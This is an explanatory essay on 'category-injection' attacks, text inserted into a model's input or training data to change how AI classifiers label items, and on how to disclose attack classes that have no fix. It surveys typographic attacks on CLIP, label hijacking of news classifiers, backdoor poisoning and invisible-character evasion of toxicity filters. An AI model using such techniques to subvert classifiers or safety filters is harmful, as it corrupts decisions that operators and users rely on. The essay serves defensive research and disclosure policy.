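# Publishing attack classes against AI systems before defences exist: the case for and against disclosing category-injection attacks

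## What category-injection attacks are

A category-injection attack is adversarial text, placed in a model's input or training data, that changes which category the model assigns to something or what a category covers. Many computer programs now use an AI model to sort things, such as to choose a newspaper section for an article or decide whether a job application meets the requirements. The program then acts on the model's answer, often without a person looking at it. Anyone who writes part of what the model processes, such as the article or the application, can try an attack.

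Someone who discovers a new attack of this kind but has no defence against it has to decide whether to publish, whom to tell first and how much to disclose. That decision depends a good deal on whether the discovery is a single trick or a general weakness, and on whether anybody could fix it.

"Category injection" is a descriptive name, not a standard term. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines prompt injection, jailbreaks and several kinds of data poisoning, but has no entry for category injection. The nearest published terms each cover only part of it. *Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) uses "class-directive injection" for an inserted instruction that names the label the attacker wants. A "typographic attack" puts written words into a picture so that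 an image model mislabels it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) summarises work by Yona and colleagues on "in-context representation hijacking", which uses repeated word substitutions to shift how a model interprets a word. A literature search for one of these terms will probably miss work that uses the other two.

### Moving an item to a category the attacker chose

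A program might sort news articles into four sections. It joins each article to a question about the article's topic and sends both to a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. The model returns a probability for each section, and the sorting program files the article under the most probable one. An attacker who controls only the article adds text that points to another section. The sorting program can't distinguish the added text from the rest of the article, so it sends all of it to the model.

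Here is how that might go for a report on a football match. The numbers are invented.

| Article sent | Sport | World news | Business | Science | Filed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Sport |
| With a weak insertion | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Sport |
| With a stronger insertion | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.01 | World news |

The weak insertion changes the probabilities a lot but doesn't affect how the match report is handled, because the program uses only the top label, which is still sport. The stronger one makes "world news" the top label, so the program puts the report on the world-news page, sends it to the phones of readers who asked for world-news alerts, and removes it from the queue that the sports editor checks. The program raises no error, because "world news" is a permitted answer and a probability of 0.74 is high enough not to look unusual.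 If the site also counts its foreign coverage every week, that count is now off by one. These mistakes matter little for a football match, but the steps are the same when the label decides whether a payment is treated as suspicious or whether a person ever reads a job application.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, report a real case in which a note added to a sports article changed a commercial model's answer from sport at 1.00 to world news at 0.80. They call this a hijack, a term they use only when the model chooses the attacker's intended category with the added text and a different category without it. If the attacker wanted world news, an article that moved to business would not count. Nor would one that the model already classified as world news, because the attacker would then get credit for the model's ordinary mistakes.

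An attacker needs to know roughly what the categories are to target one. Li and Shan point out that this is seldom hard, because many products display their results under the same labels the classifier uses. A news site, for example, lists its section names across the top of the page.

The best-known early case involved images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with text. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. Once it emerged that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed investigating attacks that used written words. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that such attacks worked and looked for examples outside the laboratory.

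OpenAI explained the mechanism in the post that accompanied the paper. One unit inside CLIP responded to pictures of piggy banks and to dollar signs, and the researchers got the model to label a dog as a piggy bank by activating that unit. Photographs of handwriting often worked too, so the attack needed only pen and paper. In the example Gizmodo reported, the team taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod with more confidence than it had when labelling the bare fruit.

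The piece of paper on the apple carried only a word, which CLIP treated as evidence about the object. Because the word wasn't a command, a filter that looks for commands would not remove it.

### Changing what a category covers

An attacker can also try to change the meaning of the label instead of altering the item. Prompts often define their labels. For example, the news program's prompt might define "sport" to include the finances of football clubs. The attack's success depends on how consistently the model applies that definition when other text in the prompt uses the word differently.

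Goworek and Dubossarsky measured this in October 2026, with no attacker involved. They chose ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives in English and paired every word with every other in both directions, giving 870 pairs. For each pair, they instructed one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as if it were the other. They then gave it an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the two words as the next word.

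The instruction worked when given on its own. For example, if "letter" stands for "mouse" in a sentence that would naturally end with "mouse", then "letter" is the substitute and "mouse" is the natural word. Averaged over the pairs, the probability of the substitute rose from 0 to 59%, and that of the natural word fell from 18% to 2%.

Next they put a single sentence between the instruction and the question. It gave no instruction and made no reference to the redefinition. When no redefinition preceded it, it had almost no effect on the answers. After a redefinition, everything depended on how the two fitted together:

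| Instruction | Sentence that follows | What happens to the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | A letter eats crumbs | Hardly changes |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | A letter eats crumbs | Reverses |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | A mouse eats crumbs | Reverses |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | A mouse eats crumbs | Weakens without reversing |

The pattern held across four rewordings of the instruction on a subset of 56 pairs. So in this model, an explicit definition behaves like one more piece of evidence, which a later sentence can outweigh. If the same is true of programs that sort items, an attacker might only need to use a word in a certain way, without mentioning the categories. The effect could reach every item the model sorts in the same context, whereas a note added to one article is aimed at that article.

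That has not yet been shown. The study covers one model and 30 hand-picked words, and because each word recurs in many pairs, the 870 pairs are far from 870 independent tests. It also measured which word the model would produce next, which is an indirect sign of how the model interprets a word and a different task from filing an article. Goworek and Dubossarsky leave open whether the effect carries over to realistic attacks.

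### Changing the training data

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can change the model's associations before any program uses it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of this attack, called data poisoning, that bear on categories. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model produce the attacker's chosen behaviour whenever an input contains a particular pattern. Their example is an image model that gives the attacker's label to any picture containing a square of white pixels. With language models, the pattern can be a word. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), it was a common first name placed before the user's question in the examples used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data). The paper's central claim is that diluting the poisoned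 examples with clean data can strengthen the effect, although one would expect a large amount of clean data to remove it. Training on poisoned examples alone produced only a small effect. The learned association is part of the model, so every copy of the model has it.

### Why inserted text can do this

A language model receives its instructions, its definitions and the evidence it must judge in one stream of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence so far, with no separate channels for data and commands.

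Developers label passages by origin, such as the user or a web search tool, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) find in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source from how it sounds rather than from its label. If so, text in a web search result can gain a user's authority when it is written like a user's instruction.

The difference between instruction and data does, however, leave some trace in a model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation and proposed a way to estimate it from outside the model. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two models to tell whether a command was something to carry out or material to summarise. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command appeared in each role, with and without quotation marks. On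 their hardest test, the classifier scored 0.92 for both models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test reversed the relation between quotation marks and role in the training data, so the classifier could not succeed by looking for quotation marks. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

Injected commands still succeed against these models. In controlled tests on one of them, Yu and colleagues could read a command's role from a direction in the model's internal state at shallower layers than those where altering the state along that direction changed which tool the model chose. So "no reliable marker" should be taken to mean that something like a marker is present, but the model's output does not reliably depend on it.

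Correct behaviour is also harder to define for a classifier than for an assistant that follows commands. An assistant summarising an email should not carry out orders it finds there, so the right behaviour is clear, at least in principle. A classifier, however, is supposed to use words that bear on the topic. A dateline or section heading is legitimate evidence about where an article belongs, and a false one sits in the same place and looks the same. This blurs the boundary between an injection and a plain lie, and some of these injections would fool a human editor too.

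### How it differs from prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction or as authoritative. Vassilev and colleagues list it under four kinds of damage: to a system's availability, to its integrity, to privacy, and through misuse. A category injection that works through the model's input belongs under integrity, because it makes the system give an answer that suits the attacker instead of the one it was built to give. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant forward private messages is also prompt injection, but it doesn't involve a category.

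Some category-injection attacks, such as poisoning training data, are not prompt injection. The apple with a paper label is also a poor fit, because CLIP had no instructions for the label to override, and David C dates the term "prompt injection" to a year later.

Sources also disagree about whether these attacks are direct or indirect. Li and Shan classify class-directive injection as direct prompt injection, meaning that the hostile text is in the input itself. NIST reserves "direct" for attacks by the system's main user and uses "indirect" for text that reaches the model through an outside source the attacker controls. A note in a submitted article is indirect by NIST's definition, and Yao and colleagues classify it that way too. The distinction matters because direct attacks come from people with access to the system, while indirect ones can come from anyone whose writing reaches it.

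A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give output its developer meant it to refuse. In category injection, every possible answer is allowed, and "world news" would be the correct answer for some other article, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives no protection. But if a classifier serves as a safeguard by labelling requests as harmful or harmless, changing its label can have the same result as a jailbreak.

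### Classes, instances and dual use

An instance is one working example of an attack, such as a single prompt or the apple with the piece of paper. An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness and still work when the wording, target or model changes. Typographic attacks look like a class. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021), which appeared in the same month as the CLIP paper, extended the idea from written words to conceptual and iconographic inputs. *Dyslexify*, a later paper that offers a partial defence for CLIP, still describes targeted misclassification through text in images. In the text setting, Yao and colleagues built five families of inserted text and tried each in three positions, which gives fifteen ways to exploit the same weakness, and there are almost certainly more.

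Knowledge of an attack class is dual use, because it helps both defenders and attackers and it is hard to inform one group without informing the other. For example, when OpenAI described typographic attacks in 2021, it also released the weights of two CLIP models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a catalogue of what individual units respond to, to help research. It said it was still deciding whether and how to release larger versions. An attacker can use such a catalogue to choose a word or symbol that will trigger a particular label. Defenders need the same access. *Dyslexify* traces typographic attacks to particular components in the later layers of CLIP and switches those components off, which is impossible without access to the model's internals.

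### Why a class may have no patch

Each instance is easy to block once somebody has seen it, since a filter can reject its exact wording. David C warns against relying on such filters, because an attack can be rephrased endlessly, and every rephrasing that works is a new instance of the same class.

He contrasts this with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a surname. Parameterised queries prevent the whole class of attack by passing the field's contents to the database strictly as a value, which the engine never runs as a command, whatever the wording. This is possible because the engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model has no such difference to enforce.

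David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection. One reason not to treat this as certain is that a future model might make proper use of the internal signal that Yu and colleagues found. For now, the available measures (training models to give instructions priority, marking which passages are data, detecting suspicious text) make attacks fail more often but do not fully prevent them. David C advises limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. The news program could, for example, require an editor's approval before an article from the sports desk appears anywhere else. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

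## How computer security discloses flaws that have no fix

People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced this decision for decades, and most now use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They first tell whoever can fix the flaw, then publish after an agreed or announced period. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private, which is called an embargo. Programmers developed this process for bugs that one company could fix with one patch. A few much broader flaws have also gone through it, and they are a better guide to what would happen with an attack class against AI models.

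### Secrecy, full publication and the compromise

Some argue that nobody should publish flaws. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, attributes this position to the defence establishment and corporate legal departments, who wanted civil or even criminal law to suppress disclosure. On this view, most attackers are not good at finding flaws, so a published description saves them the hardest part of the work, while ordinary users can do little with it until the maker ships a repair. But a company under no pressure has little reason to pay for that repair, and secrecy does not stop an attacker who already knows about the flaw.

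At the other extreme were people who posted flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq without giving companies a chance to patch them. They argued that users are entitled to know they are exposed, since they can at least switch the product off, and that companies act when they are embarrassed. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), a collection of moral dilemmas for security researchers, includes a hypothetical that makes a strong version of this case. The company that makes the faulty product belongs to an industry whose other members sue researchers and ignore private reports until there is an attack or a public outcry. If this company is like the rest, telling it first would silence the researchers for at least three years, and nobody would be working on a defence in the meantime. The researchers have to choose without knowing whether it is like the rest.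 Boucher mentions a real lawsuit from 2013, when Volkswagen sued researchers at Birmingham and Nijmegen over a weakness in its remote key system, although they had told the company first.

Coordinated disclosure combines private reporting with later publication. The private report gives the maker time to write a repair, and the publication date gives it a reason to start. In 2004 the economics were still in dispute. Eric Rescorla used data from 1988 to 2003 to argue that publishing flaws did not obviously deplete the supply of flaws any faster than reporting them privately. Ashish Arora argued that publication gave companies enough extra incentive to fix flaws to justify publishing after a delay. The next year Arora and colleagues presented data showing that disclosure made firms patch significantly faster. By about that time, according to Boucher, coordinated disclosure had prevailed in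 the core of the technology industry. Governments have since written it into law. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the US regulator of medical devices and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act among those that require manufacturers to run such a process.

Arora's result concerns how quickly a company writes a patch it already knows how to write, so it is weaker evidence about a flaw that nobody knows how to patch. Pressure might still lead more people to look for a defence, but the search could take a long time.

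### How long an embargo lasts

There is no single agreed period. The main rules differ by a factor of more than six:

| Rule | Longest normal embargo | If there is still no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux distributors' list | 14 days | The flaw becomes public |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes anyway, barring special circumstances |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Project Zero publishes the details |
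| ISO/IEC 29147 | No fixed number | Left to those involved |

CERT/CC, a US government-backed centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports to all the companies a flaw affects. It sets public disclosure for 45 days after the first report, whether or not anyone has a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update.

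In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing that each flaw exists about a week after reporting it. The notice names the maker and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. It is meant to alert companies that build on the product, which often pick up repairs late. It gives attackers little help when the product has millions of lines of code, because they learn only that there is a flaw somewhere in it. An equally short notice about a category-injection attack could give away most of the idea.

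ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, is mainly guidance for makers on how to receive reports and what to put in an advisory. The distributors' list is a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux and similar operating systems. It can keep its time limit short because its members mostly have to package and ship a fix that someone else wrote.

### Two flaws too broad to fix quietly

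In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could get a DNS server to accept a forged answer and so send everyone who relied on that server to the wrong site. The flaw was in DNS's design, so it affected the products of many companies. Their engineers met in secret in March and released patches together on 8 July.

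Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk on 6 August, so that administrators would have about a month to install the patch. On 21 July, 13 days after the patch's release, Thomas Dullien published an essentially correct guess. A security company that already knew the details then posted a fuller account by mistake. It soon took the post down, but copies had already spread. Working attack code was public within about two more days.

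The patch had itself been a clue, since anyone could see which part of the software had changed. It also left the underlying weakness in place. Before the patch, a forged answer had to match a number with about 65,000 possible values. Afterwards it also had to match a second unpredictable number, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion and made forgery impractical for most attackers, though still possible. The embargo achieved its main aim of getting a partial defence written and released before the attack was public, but after that the details stayed secret for less than half the time Kaminsky had asked for.

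Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of modern processors, had a much longer embargo. Processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed, and this leaves traces from which one program can infer another's data. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other research groups found it independently. Project Zero did not publish after its usual 90 days, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to make large and oddly urgent changes to public code, and outsiders began to guess why. The Register reported on a processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

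Operating system updates dealt with Meltdown, but Spectre turned out to be a family of attacks. Updates blocked particular Spectre attacks, often slowing computers down, while researchers went on finding others for years. CERT/CC first advised replacing the processor, then changed its advice to installing updates. During seven months of secrecy, the companies that knew about the flaws had developed partial defences. The developers of OpenBSD, a smaller operating system, had no advance notice and began work when the flaws became public.

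In both cases the fix helped reveal the flaw. An attack class with no fix would not leak that way, but someone who knows about it could still reveal it by accident, and that risk grows with each organisation told.

### Trojan Source

The nearest precedent for a category-injection attack is a pair of flaws that Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues found at Cambridge. Both depend on characters that change how a computer reads a text without changing what a person sees. Bad Characters used them to mislead language models. Trojan Source used them in source code, so that a program could do something other than what a human reviewer would expect. The researchers explained that the second flaw grew out of the first in *Trojan Source*, an announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog.

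The Trojan Source attack worked in almost every modern programming language Boucher and Anderson tried, and the most common editors gave no warning. The researchers had the idea on 26 June 2021. Between 25 July and 4 August they sent a two-page summary, including possible defences, to 13 companies and open-source projects, and they set publication for 1 November, 99 days after the first report. In September they asked CERT/CC for help, and it gave everyone a shared private message board. *Trojan Source* counts 19 organisations that the researchers contacted and three more that CERT/CC added, but Boucher's thesis gives 19 as the total including CERT/CC's additions. The researchers told the Linux distributors' list on 18 October, 14 days before publication.

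Five of the original 13 recipients paid an outside company to receive and screen reports. These companies often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless, because their screeners worked from lists of familiar flaws and this one was new. The researchers could usually get a report taken seriously by asking for a full-time employee of the client to review it. Where a recipient did its own screening, they sometimes had to go through someone they knew there. They also obtained two CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of flaws. Getting one took little more than a correctly formatted email, yet recipients gave the reports noticeably more attention once they included these numbers.

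*Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson's analysis of the disclosure process, treats it as a natural experiment because many organisations received similar reports at about the same time. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine committed to a patch. Five paid rewards totalling $11,232, though two of them had at first refused. GitHub, two other code-hosting sites, and the teams behind several editors and the Rust programming language released patches. Many of these patches were partial. GitHub, for instance, began to warn users about characters that reorder text, but not about invisible characters or look-alike letters.

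Other teams declined to block the attack. Either the programming language or the editor could block it, so a team that didn't want the work could say it was the other's job. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug", saying the problem lay with code review tools, which the Java team does not provide. The Node.js team gave a practical reason for declining. Its programs are not checked until they run, so a false alarm would do more damage.

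Companies do not usually pay rewards for flaws reported through CERT/CC, so researchers who want the money have a reason to report to each paying company separately and tell the others later. That works for a bug in one product, but it is the wrong way to report a class of flaws. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers' own summary, calls this conflict between rewards and coordinated disclosure potentially dangerous. The embargo also delayed the paper's publication. The agreed disclosure date fell during a conference's anonymous review, and although the chairs had given written permission to go public, the reviewers cited the publicity as one reason for rejecting the paper. Another conference later accepted it.

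It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved. Two recipients experimented with the technique in public before the embargo ended, and TechTarget reported that critics said people had known about this way of hiding code for years. Before publication, GitHub searched more than a billion code submissions for suspicious characters. Of the results, 98.8% were false alarms, but the rest included a few uses of similar techniques. The deadline seems to have mattered more than the secrecy, since it led several teams to have patches ready on the same day. Publication also helped, because the team behind Julia, a scientific programming language, had not been told in advance and fixed the problem after reading about it.

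### Bad Characters

The earlier flaw is closer to the subject, because it changed how models classified text. In one of the researchers' examples, invisible changes to an insult lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, they lowered a model's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%. This fits the definition of a category-injection attack, although it exploits the way computers encode characters and needs no words that argue for another label. One invisible change was enough to make the vulnerable models much less accurate, and three could make most of them useless.

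The response was very different from the response to Trojan Source:

| | Trojan Source | Bad Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Told before publication | At least 19 organisations | Four suppliers of language systems |
| Route | Formal reports, CERT/CC, CVE numbers | Messages to contacts at the companies |
| Result | Nine committed to a patch | One supplier had partly fixed one product after two years |

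The one supplier was Google. Its translation system became resistant to invisible characters and look-alike letters, but not to characters that reorder text. In 2022 the researchers wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that they had heard Microsoft was working on a fix too. More than two years after the first contact, Boucher still counted Google as the only exception.

He offers several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money. People who build operating systems expect to ship patches quickly, whereas data scientists come from a different culture. Customers expect a language model to be wrong some of the time. Newspapers wrote far more about Trojan Source. Even inside one company, the security team and the language team could each assume that the other would deal with the flaw.

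The cost of retraining can't fully explain the near-total inaction, because the researchers had also proposed cleaning up the text before it reaches the model, which requires no retraining. Some applications can't discard unusual characters because languages such as Arabic and Hebrew need some of them, but that hardly explains it either. The two disclosures also took different routes. The researchers didn't report Bad Characters to reward programmes, because they doubted that those programmes would accept flaws in machine learning. Nor did the AI companies face the pressure that CVE numbers and a large joint disclosure put on the makers of programming tools. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in response was due to the recipients being AI companies. A researcher who used the formal route today might get a better response, and AI developers now have more channels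 for receiving such reports.

Still, this flaw had a known defence that was fairly easy to apply, and most of those who could have applied it did not. Invisible text continued to cause problems in newer systems. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models and found that susceptibility to it varied by provider.

### Whether an embargo still protects anyone

In 2026 maintainers of open-source software began to question the embargo. AI models had become good at finding bugs, and volunteers were struggling to read all the reports. Risky Bulletin's article *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, named after an Anthropic model, described maintainers losing patience, reward programmes closing or banning AI-written reports, and some security firms publishing unfixed flaws to get attention.

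Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote on the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April that if a researcher had used a language model to find a bug, he was tempted to assume that anyone else could find it the same way and to give up on keeping it private. He also worried that companies train their models on what users type, so if a maintainer asked a chatbot for help with a secret bug, the chatbot might later reveal it to another user.

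The next day, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) gave a maintainer's view of embargoes. Stanley's projects allow an embargo of at most 90 days. People had so many reports to handle in private that they were making mistakes that broke embargoes before the fixes were ready. Developers were already using public AI services on embargoed bugs because they couldn't keep up otherwise. Stanley also argues that if a report is public from the start, the whole community can help with it, instead of a few tired people.

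Jacob Bachmeyer added that an embargo may not keep attackers out, because a second person running the same tool could find the same bug. That person might send the maintainers a duplicate report, but if they were dishonest, attacks would begin while the maintainers were still keeping the bug secret. Secrecy also slows the repair, so an ineffective embargo can leave users exposed for longer. He suggested that maintainers treat duplicate reports as a sign that a bug is already partly public, and end the embargo. Alan Coopersmith pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to have reached similar conclusions.

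On the other side, Dahlman (2026) thought the fear about training data was misplaced, at least for now. The distributors' list allows 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main worry. Stanley relayed colleagues' estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is comfortably longer than most embargoes but shorter than the one for Meltdown and Spectre. The colleagues also said that business contracts often forbid the AI company to learn from a customer's text, and that using these services to find bugs is slow and expensive.

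Dahlman's better point was that an embargo is more likely to hold if the bug cost a lot to find. A bug that turns up when somebody runs a small free model on a home computer is practically public, but an embargo may well hold for one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He also argued that AI has made finding bugs easier without making fixing them equally easier, so publishing at once interrupts maintainers more often without producing repairs any sooner.

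ROI AI (2026), posting from a company's sales address, claimed good results from using AI to collect flaws that engineers describe carelessly in public. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine promoting a product. The post is a poor source, but the practice it describes would be easy enough for an attacker to copy. Stanley took a middle position and, for the time being, would tell colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services when an embargo was necessary.

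Dahlman's test is the useful one for a category-injection attack. An embargo might hold for some time if the attack needs an unusual insight, but if a curious person would come across it in an afternoon, secrecy mostly keeps it from the defenders. The result is not encouraging, because anyone with an ordinary account can try inserted text on a commercial model and see at once from the returned labels whether it worked. The people on the mailing list, however, were arguing about the best way to get bugs fixed, and both sides assumed there would be a fix.

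### A known owner, a possible fix and a date

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder being able to reach someone responsible for fixing the flaw, which is often impossible even with ordinary software. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes an attempt to warn services whose text-message links were exposing users' data. The researchers got no response about 132 domains and could not reach anyone at 27 others. One provider had assumed that their email was a scam because it received so many false reports. With an attack class against language models, the problem is instead that too many parties share responsibility. The developer can make the attack fail more often and the news site can limit the damage, but neither can do the other's part. Each can therefore use the other as an excuse not to act, as the makers of compilers and editors could with Trojan Source.

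The second assumption is that the owner can fix the flaw once they know about it. Cattell and colleagues explain why this fits trained models badly. A fix may mean retraining the model, redesigning it or narrowing its purpose, and it is often unclear whether there is a flaw at all, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. An easy method for getting any email past a spam filter is worth reporting, whereas a single missed email is weak evidence of a flaw. By the same reasoning, a note that repeatedly moves football reports to "world news" demonstrates a flaw in a way that one misplaced report does not. Even then, the developer of a model that people use over the internet can change it without telling anyone. After such a change, an outsider can no longer reproduce the fault or easily check whether a reworded version of the note still works.

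A private report does not always lead to a repair, even when one is available. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) followed 129 organisations whose computer systems had ordinary, fixable weaknesses. In March the researchers privately emailed reports that covered 40 of them. Eight months later the organisations had fixed about half of the serious problems, and those that had received a report had done no better than the rest, so a single email apparently had no added effect. A trade newspaper had printed a summary of the results in April, without naming anyone, which may have prompted both groups to make repairs.

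The third assumption, that the embargo is finite, holds up better. A deadline is easy to set for a flaw with no fix, and CERT/CC's rule of publishing after 45 days already allows for such flaws. It is harder to decide what the time is for. If everyone is waiting for a complete repair, no date is late enough, and each extension looks as reasonable as the last. The DNS and processor embargoes were meant only to get partial defences written and installed. An embargo on a category-injection attack might similarly give companies that use a model time to find out which of their decisions depend on its labels and to add checks to the most serious ones. That work takes weeks or months and doesn't require a complete fix.

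## Testing whether the finding is a class and whether any defence works

Before telling twenty organisations that they share a weakness nobody can fix, the finder can test whether they do share it and whether any defence works. If the discovery is one prompt that works on one model, that model's developer can block it and the other nineteen organisations have nothing to do. If a partial defence exists, the report should include it so that the recipients can start installing it during the embargo.

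To claim a new attack class with no defence, researchers have to show four things. The attack must keep working when the model, wording and task change. A single weakness must explain the successes, since unrelated tricks would be separate findings. That weakness must differ from those already named. Existing defences must fail, including against an attacker who knows about them. No standards body sets these criteria, but recipients of the report will want to know whether each is met.

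### Does it work on more than one model?

The study by Yao and colleagues is a good example of the first test. They took 200 news articles about world news, sport, business, or science and technology, and randomly assigned each a wrong section as the attacker's target. They attacked every article with all five of their text families, placing each text before the article, after it, or in a separate notes field. They then gave the modified articles to five systems: a commercial model sold for this kind of decision, two general language models, a small open decision model, and a classifier built on an older kind of language model. Outside providers hosted the first three, and the researchers ran the other two.

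Depending on the system, 15–54% of attempts hijacked the answer, meaning the system gave the attacker's target, not counting articles already filed under that target. Without inserted text, the systems filed 78–90% of articles correctly. The five systems differ enough in design that a quirk of one product can't explain the hijacks.

The researchers then tried two other sorting tasks, each with three new families of text. One used encyclopaedia entries about companies, athletes, animals and films, which the systems sorted almost perfectly when not under attack. The other used questions from an advice site, in four categories that are easy to confuse. Kimi-K3, one of the general models, gave the attacker's answer in only 36 of about 1,800 attempts on the encyclopaedia entries, but in 337 on the advice questions. A researcher who tested only Kimi-K3 on the encyclopaedia entries would have concluded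 that the attack fails 98% of the time.

All three tasks used English text and four categories, so it's unclear whether the rates would be similar for a system with two labels or thirty.

### Does one weakness explain the successes?

Different wordings of an attack can succeed for different reasons, so a researcher looking for a common cause can test the attack's parts separately. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) did this with Laya, an open model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. A command that named no option moved Laya to the attacker's choice 5% of the time, compared with 2% for an unrelated word. Sentences that named the attacker's option worked far more often, and even a sentence denying that the option was correct worked 32% of the time. In this model, the option's name mattered more than the command.

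That isn't true of every model. In a version Khan and P fine-tuned themselves, the denial worked only 3% of the time, and a sentence generally needed a claim or command as well as the name. Training had changed the weakness, but most of the same attacks still worked to some extent.

Another way to test whether attacks share a cause is to repair the model against one and see whether it resists others better. When Khan and P retrained Laya on a single family of inserted sentences, it became much more resistant to other families of sentences, including some they had kept out of the training. Retraining on all four families they had set aside for building defences cut the success rate of new sentence attacks from 33% to 3%. The success rate of attacks that used unusual or invisible characters, much like those in Bad Characters, fell by only about 3 points from 35%. The sentence and character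 attacks therefore look more like two classes than one. If a researcher had announced both under one name, a developer might have retrained against the sentences and believed the whole problem was nearly solved.

### Is it different from what people have already named?

A new name is useful if it picks out attacks that the old names, and the defences designed around them, tend to miss. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Beyond Instruction Override*, arguing that tests of prompt injection concentrate on inserted commands, and that text is an attack because its source lacks authority. They define outside text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. Under this definition, a false statement about something the source does have the right to decide is ordinary misinformation.

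Asking what a writer is entitled to decide helps distinguish an injection from a lie. A football reporter is entitled to report the score, so a wrong score is misinformation. But the reporter isn't entitled to choose the newspaper's section, so a false note about where the editors have filed the article is an injection. A false dateline is harder to place, because the reporter normally supplies the dateline and the classifier may rely on it.

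Zhang and colleagues tested the definition experimentally. They built 90 cases in which an AI agent handles office work, a software project or disputes between buyers and sellers, and ran them on five models. Within each case, they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful result the same, and changed only how the inserted text justified that result. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, attacks on the agent's goal, the familiar kind, succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for attacks that misinterpreted what the agent was looking at and 12.1% for those that misstated the current facts.

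The harmful result was the same throughout, so that gap is good evidence that a defence can look better than it is when its designers test only the familiar kind of attack. The researchers still treat all of these attacks as prompt injection, widening an existing class instead of announcing a new one. That seems right because the weakness is the same.

In *Targeted injection attack toward the semantic layer of large language models* (*Frontiers in Computer Science*, 2025), Zhang and Aman arrange conflicts over information in a pyramid, from physical signals at the bottom to meaning, values and belief at the top. They claim that attacks on the "semantic layer" will become the main battlefield of security. They also propose a framework in which many AI agents, playing people from different cultures and professions, work together on attacks and learn from the results.

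Zhang and Aman explain how to calculate the framework's success rate, but they don't give one when they describe it. Their evidence that semantic attacks work comes from a review of other people's experiments on poisoned training data, jailbreaks in less common languages, and altered images and audio. Those experiments show that the individual attacks work, but not that the attacks share a weakness or that the proposed framework would work. They say the wider version of the pyramid, which also covers social groups, is "based solely on intuitive insights".

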